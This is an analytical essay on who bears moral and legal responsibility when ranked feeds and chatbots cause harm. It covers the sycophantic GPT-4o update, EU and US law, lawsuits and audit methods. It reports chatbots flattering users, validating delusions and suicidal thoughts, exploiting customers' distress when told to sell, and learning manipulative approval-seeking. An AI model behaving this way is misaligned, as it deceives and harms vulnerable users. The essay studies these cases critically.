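Even when a harm is foreseeable, it may be unclear who should have foreseen it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands as a situation in which a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. A passage from their book in Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* explains that this can happen when no individual knows enough to foresee a harm that would be obvious if everyone pooled their knowledge.

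Suppose one team at a platform knows that replies bring users back, another knows that many replies are angry, and a third sets how much weight replies get in ranking posts. None of them knows that raising this weight will spread infuriating posts, but they could work it out together in a short meeting. The company may be negligent for never holding that meeting, even if each team did its own job well.

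*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses "responsibility gap" more loosely, for cases where several people are to blame and it is hard to tell how much each is. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. An investigation can answer many questions about who did what in such a case, whereas in a true responsibility gap no investigation would find anyone to blame.

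In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability: the problem of many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) updates her analysis for machine learning. A company that says "the algorithm" spread hateful posts is blaming the computer, since people at the company decided what the algorithm should maximise.

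### Duties to prevent further harm

People can be to blame for harm that has already happened, which philosophers call backward-looking responsibility. They can also have a duty to prevent future harm, called forward-looking responsibility, whether or not they were to blame for any in the past.

In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, published on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze compares developers to parents. A parent whose child misbehaves may have done nothing wrong, but we still expect the parent to apologise, explain and help put things right. Goetze argues that the people who build and deploy a system should likewise take responsibility for it by explaining its decisions, correcting its errors and replacing it if they can't explain it. Taken literally, the last demand would rule out almost every modern feed and chatbot. It is more realistic to ask a company to find out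 why its system tends to produce a harmful kind of output.

As the 2025 chapter points out, a programmer may be able to fix a biased system without anyone punishing the person who caused the bias. But someone must have the duty to fix it, and the obvious candidate is whoever can. Only X, for example, can change the weights in its own feed. Ability can't be the only basis for the duty, though. As the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects, the person best placed to prevent one harm may have something more important to do. That might excuse a volunteer who maintains a small feed on Bluesky, but hardly a company that already employs people to adjust its ranking.

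### The company and its staff

The company that runs a feed or chatbot usually has more control and knowledge than anyone else. It decides what the training rewards, runs the A/B tests and can withdraw a version that goes wrong. Outsiders often can't see the results, so they can't warn the company about problems that only the tests reveal. The company also earns money from the system, which makes it fairer to expect it to pay for precautions.

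A company's best defence is that it can't be to blame for harm it didn't cause. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes. They can't rule out long-term effects on a whole society, but they make it hard to justify blaming Facebook's ranking for American polarisation in general. The case for blaming a company is stronger when experiments have found an effect, such as the shift in opinions when people switched on X's ranked feed.

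Individual employees have much less control. An engineer who improves predictions of which posts will get replies may have no say in how much replies count in the ranking, and somebody else would probably do the work if the engineer refused. Employees who learn of a serious harm can still warn their managers or, if that fails, go public, as the former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen did in 2021. Managers who order the work are more responsible than the people who carry it out, but an order doesn't fully excuse someone who understands what the work will do.

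### The users' share

Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice-president, made the case for users' responsibility in *You and the Algorithm* (Clegg, 2021), where he rejects the idea that users are powerless victims. In the full essay, which SmartCompany republished, he compares a feed to a dinner that a couple make together. One partner chooses the ingredients, and the other decides what to cook with them. Similarly, users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the algorithm ranks the resulting posts. City AM's *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* quotes him as saying that "we need to look at ourselves in the mirror".

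Users plausibly bear some of the responsibility. They decide whether to answer an insult, and many could switch to a chronological feed but don't. They may also have duties about what they pay attention to. In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar (2024) describe a babysitter who spends the evening staring at a phone, which is negligent even if the child sleeps throughout. They argue that citizens of a democracy owe one another attention too, for instance when a crowd attacks the Capitol.

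But Schuster and Lazar also think that paying attention well is a skill, which people learn through practice and feedback. If a recommender system decides what deserves attention, its users get less practice, which could weaken the skill they need to resist the system.

Users also know much less than the company. Clegg acknowledges that users have limited insight into why a post appears, and that Facebook's decision-makers set the algorithm's parameters. A person who replies to a false post to correct it is unlikely to know that the system may treat the reply as a sign that they want more posts like it. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* criticises Clegg for assuming that users can make free and informed decisions.

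### Does choosing count as consent?

Clegg's comparison also assumes that the shopper's tastes are independent of the cook. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched to X's ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, so the feed influenced the choices it was supposed to respond to. If the system helped to form a preference, a company can't treat that preference alone as proof that users consented to what they got.

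Such choices may still count as consent, because outside influences shape everyone's preferences. Someone who loves opera because their parents played it at home can still freely choose to buy a ticket. Outside influence undermines consent only if something else is wrong with how the preference formed.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster describes how people unconsciously adapt their preferences to the options they have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes these adaptive preferences, which tend to reverse when the old options return, from preferences gained by learning, which usually don't. The X users who turned off the ranked feed kept their opinions, which might suggest learning, but they also kept following the same accounts, so their options may not have changed enough to test this. The fable is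 also an imperfect match, since the fox gives up a desire and a feed may create one.

The philosopher John Christman offers a test that fits feeds better. Roughly, people are autonomous in having a desire if they wouldn't have resisted its development had they been paying attention to the process. Their lack of resistance must not result from something that impairs their ability to reflect, so a system can't pass the test by making its users unable to object. If a feed interested someone in climate policy by showing them good explanations, they would probably not mind finding out. But a person who now spends every evening arguing with strangers might mind a great deal if they learned that the system promoted whatever posts they replied to.

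Researchers do not seem to have asked users Christman's question directly. Volunteers in Milli and colleagues' study were less keen to see more political tweets like those in Twitter's ranked feed than like those in its chronological feed. This suggests that some would have objected, although the researchers asked them about tweets and not about how their preferences had formed.

On Christman's test, a company that wants to rely on its users' choices should tell them how its system influences those choices. But even an informed user who accepts a feed that makes them angry can't consent on behalf of the people they go on to insult.

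Consent is a separate matter from responsibility. Someone who threatens a stranger after an hour of infuriating posts is to blame for the threat, even if they never agreed to see those posts. The company may also be to blame for promoting the posts. The user's blame doesn't reduce the company's, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

### Posters, shared responsibility and the system itself

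People who deliberately post falsehoods meet both conditions of blame more clearly than most platform staff, because they know what they are saying and choose to say it. The ranking may bring them an audience, but it doesn't make them lie. The same goes for someone who instructs a chatbot to deceive. It is harder to blame people who gradually learn from likes that angry posts do well. Many of them mean what they write, and none of them alone has much effect on what everyone else sees.

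Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, proposes sharing responsibility among designers, the organisations that deploy a system, its users and its regulators. Each party's share would depend on how well it could anticipate risks and intervene. This fits how the effects arise better than blaming one party does. The danger is that each party will blame the others. Karpova says that sharing responsibility isn't meant to dilute it, but leaves open who should compensate the victims. A workable version has to assign each party specific duties, such as testing a new ranking before release.

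One could also blame the system. In their Cardiff University essay, Pepp and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is the manipulator in their Instagram example. A chatbot seems an even better candidate for blame than a feed, because it can give reasons, refuse requests and apologise.

Most philosophers deny that current systems are morally responsible. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, blame makes sense only if its target can be affected by it, physically or mentally, and current machines can't be. Being able to feel isn't enough, since a dog can feel pain but isn't to blame for knocking over a vase. Karpova adds that machines lack consciousness, intentions and moral reasoning. Being able to retrain a chatbot that behaves badly doesn't make it blameworthy, just as being able to repair a faulty brake doesn't make the brake blameworthy.

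The 2025 chapter leaves open whether this could change. In its thought experiment, a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells one by one with microchips that do the same job, and the chapter suggests it would be rash to declare the resulting body incapable of pain. For now, blaming the system mainly takes attention away from the people who can change it. Pepp and colleagues don't use their conclusion that way, since they still expect companies to take precautions.

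### A ranking that learns from angry replies

Suppose a platform gives replies heavy weight when ranking posts because it wants to encourage conversation, and its system starts promoting posts that make people angry. If the company had no reason to expect this, its ignorance might excuse it. But it is hard to believe that a large platform would have no reason to expect it, since people have been arguing online for decades. Failing to check what kind of replies the system was rewarding would probably be negligent.

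The company is more to blame for the effect once it knows about it. According to Nikita Bier, X knew about this effect before it changed how it counted replies, so for a time it could have reduced the effect but hadn't. Waiting a few weeks to test a remedy would be reasonable, but leaving the weights alone for a year because replies were good for business would be reckless, since the company would knowingly be taking an unjustified risk with its users. How serious the wrong is also depends on how much harm the posts did, and there is better evidence that they make people angry for a while than that they cause lasting hostility.

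Users who reply angrily are responsible for what they write, but hardly responsible for the ranking unless they know how it works. Someone who writes infuriating posts because they know the ranking rewards such posts is responsible for exploiting it. This doesn't excuse the company, because the company provides the reward.

### An update that flatters users before anyone notices

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o looks more like a responsibility gap, because nobody set out to make the chatbot sycophantic. But OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and that its written guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy. It was researching related problems but hadn't made that work part of its release process. The year before, Williams and colleagues had published their simulations of training on users' approval.

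OpenAI could therefore have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if it couldn't have foreseen what the chatbot would tell a particular user. Its situation resembles John's at the gym, except that the warning sign was harder to read. The testers who had doubts about the model didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. That points to negligence rather than recklessness. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the missing tests and the testers' doubts as signs that OpenAI released the update too early. OpenAI described the release as "the wrong call" and accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

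OpenAI met much of its duty to prevent further harm by withdrawing the update within days, though this doesn't excuse the original mistake. If it had kept the flattering version for months because people liked it, it would have been as reckless as a platform that knowingly keeps promoting infuriating posts.

The users who gave flattering answers a thumbs-up bear little or no blame, because they were honestly reporting what they liked and most had no idea how the company would use their ratings. Users in delusional spirals and the chatbot influence each other, but influence alone doesn't make the users blameworthy. Someone who is losing touch with reality has less control over the conversation than usual, and the chatbot's agreement removes one reason they might have had to doubt themselves.

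### An order to promote a falsehood

When a person knows a claim is false and orders a chatbot to convince others of it, most of the blame falls on that person, even if they don't know that the chatbot will succeed. Rosen imagines a man called Dorfman who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar instead, puts it in his wife's tea and kills her. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he arguably didn't know that he was poisoning her, but he is just as much to blame as if he had.

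The developer can share the blame if it could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it with reasonable effort. GPT-5.2 usually resisted Costello and colleagues' instructions to promote conspiracy theories, so strong safeguards are possible. Developers who have seen those results have less excuse for not adding them. A developer that lets anyone download and modify its model loses most of its control over it afterwards, so it is mainly responsible for the decision to release it.

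Someone deceived by a chatbot may repeat the falsehood to others. They don't mean to mislead anyone, so whether they are to blame depends on whether they should have checked it. It seems harsh to blame someone for believing a chatbot that had a confident answer to every objection, but less harsh if they pass on a serious accusation against a neighbour without looking for other evidence.

Some instructions make deception or other misconduct likely without asking for it. Most of the chatbots that Jiang and colleagues told to promote a company's preferred option used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. A manager who gave such an instruction might honestly say they didn't intend this. But the developer could have tested for the behaviour before release, and the manager could have read some of the conversations. If the manager reads them and leaves the instruction in place, the exploitation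 is no longer an accident, and the manager is to blame for it, along with any developer that knew about it and did nothing.

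## What do law and outside oversight require of the companies?

The law doesn't prohibit every design that a company can be blamed for, and a company can break the law without hurting anyone. The European Union (EU) requires large platforms and AI developers to follow rules set in advance. The United States has few such federal rules, so much of its law on feeds and chatbots comes from the states and from lawsuits over past harm.

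### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. A company breaks the main ban only if all of the following are true:

1. It sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
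4. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

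The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention, but the phrase about effects doesn't. According to the Act's preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, go further and apply the ban to systems that learned to manipulate without anyone wanting them to. One example is a system that learned to win human approval by manipulative means, as the chatbot did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. On this reading, the ban is closer to Pepp and colleagues' account of manipulation than to accounts that require a manipulator with an aim.

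The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday influence. A feed that learns to infuriate a user will usually fall outside the ban, because a bad mood is not a significant harm and the user may not make any decision because of it. The ban is more likely to cover a chatbot that calls a weak business plan brilliant if the user then invests their savings in it, but someone would still have to show that the user would otherwise have kept the money. In Jiang and colleagues' airline scenario, the customer stood to lose $270 by taking the voucher, which is probably too little to count as significant harm, even if the sales pitch was unfair.

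### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signatories must examine four risks for every such model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

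The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Developers must test their models for this risk, decide in advance how much of it is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office.

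This definition fits a propaganda campaign much better than sycophancy, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone has no strategy and pushes its users in different directions, even if it misleads more people in total. Sycophancy may still be covered, since developers must also consider other systemic risks, including risks to public health, but the code doesn't require every signatory to test for it specifically. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

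### What the Digital Services Act requires of feeds

The EU's main law on feeds is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Every online platform except the smallest must explain in its terms of service which factors matter most in its recommendations, why they matter, and how users can change them. A platform could comply by stating that it considers likes, replies and viewing time, without revealing their exact weights. X's published code is far more detailed than the law requires.

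Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

- They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning that it doesn't rely on personal data to predict what a user will like. A chronological feed qualifies.
- Every year, and before any change likely to have a critical effect, they must assess the risks their services create for public debate, elections, children and users' mental health, among other things. The assessment has to cover the recommender system.
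- They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, and pay for an independent audit each year.
- They must give researchers access to public data. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks.

A company can offer a feed without profiling and still discourage people from using it. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and keep it, because the apps kept switching them back to the profiled one. A lasting setting removes that obstacle, but the profiled feed remains the default.

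### Decisions against X, TikTok and Meta

The Commission enforces the largest platforms' duties and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Its main actions on ranking, addictive design or researchers' access are as follows.

| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | Checkmarks, advertising records, data for researchers | Fine of €120 million |
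| 26 January 2026 | X | Grok and the recommender system | Investigation |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. Only X's fine was a final decision, the first for non-compliance with the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X had sold blue checkmarks without verifying the buyers, kept a poor public record of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted data (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The fine did not concern how X ranks posts. In July 2026, the Commission accepted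 X's proposed measures to remedy the infringements (Boursorama, 2026, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*).

The European Commission has been investigating X's recommender system since December 2023. In January 2026 it extended that investigation and opened another into Grok, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The extension covers X's move to a recommender based on Grok, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*.

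The Grok case exposed a weakness in letting companies assess their own risks, although it began with sexualised images rather than persuasion. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although people use it inside X. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Users of Grok later generated at least 23,000 such images. If a company can leave a chatbot out of its report, it can also leave out the chatbot's effects on people's beliefs. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

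### TikTok's viewing-time signal

The November finding against TikTok deals most directly with engagement ranking. European officials told reporters it was the first time an EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and they believed it was the first such action anywhere (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

The Commission alleges that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. It warns in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that this can damage mental health, especially that of children and vulnerable adults. It accuses TikTok of failing both to assess the risk properly and to reduce it. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the finding also matters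 for other large platforms with similar feeds.

The European Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, and make its controls easier to find (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The Commission considers the "not interested" button ineffective, which fits Mozilla's results for the same button on YouTube. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

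In Milli and colleagues' experiment on Twitter, ranking by stated preferences produced a less angry feed, which gives the approach some support. But nobody seems to have shown that it would help a depressed teenager, who may sincerely ask for sad videos. TikTok could run an A/B test to find out, which would give the Commission better evidence than either side's prediction.

TikTok also faces the Commission's preliminary finding from February about infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, the Commission made a similar accusation against Meta over features said to encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*).

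The maximum fine of 6% of revenue could reach about $11 billion for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. But the American government is pressing the EU to scale back its enforcement, as Vergnolle notes, so the maximum is a poor guide to what the Commission will actually impose.

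### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or reject it, and it would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit any online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The DSA has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that other EU laws already regulate. Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface, such as a chatbot's website. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it would not require significant harm.

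Article 17 would require companies to let users switch off features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the duty would extend to features that a company could reasonably foresee would encourage compulsive use, so a company couldn't defend itself by saying its algorithm had discovered the habit-forming pattern on its own.

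Consumer law has traditionally concentrated on purchases, but most people don't buy anything from a feed. The proposal therefore treats the choice to continue using a service as a commercial decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A design that manipulates people into scrolling for another hour could then be unfair even if they spend no money.

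Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered making companies turn such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among people who answered its consultation and supported action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. Most of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had stayed with X's ranked feed although they could easily switch, which supports the objection.

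The opposite criticism is that the law regulates an addiction that doctors don't recognise. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe reading a gripping novel. The word "addictive" now appears for the first time in the operative text of proposed EU laws, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). ITIF's argument is a good reason to avoid that word, but a weaker reason to oppose an off switch, because people who aren't addicted may still want to stop videos from starting automatically.

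### Section 230 and the platform's own speech

In the United States, anyone who sues a company over a recommendation must first overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory video on YouTube, the victim can sue the user but generally not YouTube. Courts disagree about whether that protection also covers YouTube's decision to recommend the video to other users.

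In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted content moderation, the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its standards. The Court concluded that the First Amendment's protection of free speech therefore covers that activity. The majority expressly left open whether the protection also covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, without regard to any content standards.

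Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning against a platform. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, had died after attempting a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok's "For You" page had recommended to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit held that Section 230 doesn't protect a platform's selection if that selection is the platform's own speech, because the section covers only information from others. The ruling allowed her family to continue with its case.

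This argument may go too far. Every platform selects and arranges posts, so if courts always treated this as the platform's own speech, Section 230 would have little left to protect. Other courts have refused to follow *Anderson*. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit rejected the claim because deciding which posts to display is part of what publishers do.

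A New York appeals court reached a similar result in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a case about the racist shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo. The majority argued that Section 230 protects platforms if recommending a post amounts to publishing somebody else's speech, and that the First Amendment protects them if it is their own speech. The second argument needs more support, since the First Amendment doesn't prevent all liability for speech, as cases of fraud and defamation show. The Supreme Court left open whether Section 230 covers recommendations when it decided *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023.

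### Trials over addictive design

Lawyers for young users have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over how the apps work instead of what people post on them. In the first such case to reach a jury, a 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M. claimed that features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications had made her use YouTube and Instagram compulsively from childhood and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The judge told jurors not to hold the remaining companies liable for what users posted.

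In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and failed to warn users of the dangers. It awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. The same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child safety. Both companies disputed the verdicts.

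The Los Angeles case was a test for thousands of similar ones, so what other juries might award matters more than the $6 million. The jury had to decide only about one person, so its verdict isn't scientific evidence that autoplay harms teenagers in general. Design and content are also hard to separate, because endless scrolling keeps people awake only if they want to watch the videos.

### Lawsuits over chatbot conversations

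Chatbot companies find it harder to invoke Section 230 because their own systems write the replies. They have relied mainly on the First Amendment and on disputing that the chatbot caused the harm.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to one of the characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, and she allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product. Garcia had also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

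The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. More families and users sued in November 2025, including Allan Brooks, who had gone through a delusional spiral.

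These suits make sycophancy a basis for legal claims. The Raines argue that a chatbot designed to please users and keep them talking is a defective product. This claim doesn't require proof that anyone at OpenAI intended harm. OpenAI's statements about its sycophantic update could help plaintiffs show that the company knew of the general danger. But they don't show that the danger caused a particular death, and OpenAI released that update two weeks after Adam Raine died.

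### State laws and the Federal Trade Commission

States began to regulate companion chatbots before the courts had settled any of this. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, requires operators to publish a protocol for conversations about suicide. For users they know to be children, operators must also prevent sexual content and suggest a break every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

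Neither law limits how much a chatbot may flatter or agree with its users. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use, but legislators removed that provision. Reminders that a chatbot is a machine address a real problem, because the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' chat logs often presented themselves as sentient. But the reminders don't help users who already know the chatbot is a machine and believe what it says for that reason.

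The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law, and nothing published shows that the investigation focuses on sycophancy.

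The FTC could use its existing powers against sycophantic chatbots. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Rathje and colleagues found that people consider a validating chatbot unbiased, which suggests that many couldn't avoid the injury. The FTC would still have to show that the injury is substantial.

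### How outsiders can check a system

All these laws depend on someone finding out what a system does. Outsiders have several methods, and each misses something.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | What a feed recommends after a chosen pattern of behaviour | How real people behave, and how the feed affects them |
| Donated data | What real users saw or wrote, often over months | What they would have seen under another ranking, and people who don't donate |
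| Browser extensions | What appears on a real user's screen, and the effect of changing it | Most use of phone apps |
| Platform data | Reach, ranking scores and past A/B tests, if the company has to disclose them | Anything researchers don't know to ask for |
| Developers' own tests | What an unreleased model can do to volunteers | Effects that build up over months, and results the developer doesn't publish |

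Outside audits can prompt enforcement. According to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026), the Commission's November finding closely echoes two major studies of TikTok that Amnesty International had already published. The studies documented how the feed could draw children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content.

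Donated data depend on volunteers, but EU privacy law helps by entitling people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Browser extensions are the only outside method in the table that can also run an experiment, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X. Platforms sometimes resist outside research. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political advertisements from volunteers, citing users' privacy. Privacy is a real concern, since a volunteer's feed also contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part, but it also gives platforms a convenient reason to refuse researchers access.

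Chatbots are harder to audit than feeds because the conversations are private and different each time. Sharma and colleagues found severe cases in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations. At that rate, an outsider who held 1,000 test conversations would have a 54% chance of encountering at least one severe case, and would need about 3,900 conversations for a 95% chance. This assumes the test conversations resemble real ones, which they won't unless the tester can convincingly imitate people in a crisis. The company can search millions of real conversations, so giving outsiders a right to see its results may be more useful than any number of outside tests.

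### Developers' tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets capability levels at which the company must take extra precautions. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm.

The company's researchers described a way to measure such abilities in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They separate how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) from how far it changes what people believe or do (efficacy). They tested one model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. When told to manipulate, the model did so and changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour.

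How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. A regulator who ranked models by counting guilt trips and false promises in transcripts could therefore misjudge which are more dangerous. Results also varied between topics and countries, so a model that passes a test on health advice in Britain might fail one on investments in India.

Unlike audits of deployed products, tests like these can examine a model before the public uses it. But they mostly measure what happens when someone tells a model to manipulate people, and chatbots often harm people without such an instruction. The experiments also expose volunteers to little risk, for good ethical reasons. And the company that runs the test has an interest in the result. To reduce this problem, the EU's code of practice generally requires signatories to involve independent evaluators as well.

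### The free-speech objection

A government that can tell a platform how to rank posts could use that power to make its critics' posts harder to see. This objection to regulating ranking is strongest against rules that favour particular content. If a law required bridging-based ranking, for example, officials or courts would have to decide which posts are divisive. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* would make such a law very hard to defend.

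Many of the rules avoid this problem because they do not depend on content. A right to a feed without profiling does not favour any opinion, and neither does an off switch for autoplay. The Commission's demand that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal also applies regardless of what a video says. However, the Commission justifies the demand by the effects of videos on certain subjects, so an American court might treat it as a rule about content.

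Supporters of regulation also rely on what *Moody* left open. If a feed shows people whatever they are likely to click on, without the company judging what is worth reading, it is hard to say what the company is expressing. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit allowed California to enforce most of a law that restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. Platforms can reply, as Li and Gao argue, that choosing the weights is a judgement about value. They can also reply that real feeds mix predicted engagement with content standards. Users have an interest too, because a rule that hides posts from them restricts what they can read even if the platform has no right to complain.

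### Proving harm to one person

Most civil claims in the United States require proof that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. Statistics about small average effects can't provide that proof. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 teenagers would develop an eating disorder without a feed, and 13 in 1,000 do with it. Only 3 of the 13 cases, or 23%, are due to the feed, so on these figures alone each of the 13 teenagers would lose in court. Yet if ten million teenagers use the feed, it causes 30,000 extra cases.

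Evidence about the individual can change that probability. In K.G.M.'s trial, jurors heard about her history and saw the companies' internal documents. They had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her injury, even if it wasn't the only cause. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases often have better evidence, because a full transcript shows what the chatbot wrote to the person and when. But a transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and defendants will point to earlier illness or trouble at home. Claims about political radicalisation are even weaker. In *M.P. v. Meta*, the Fourth Circuit also found that the complaint didn't plausibly show that Facebook had caused the shooting.

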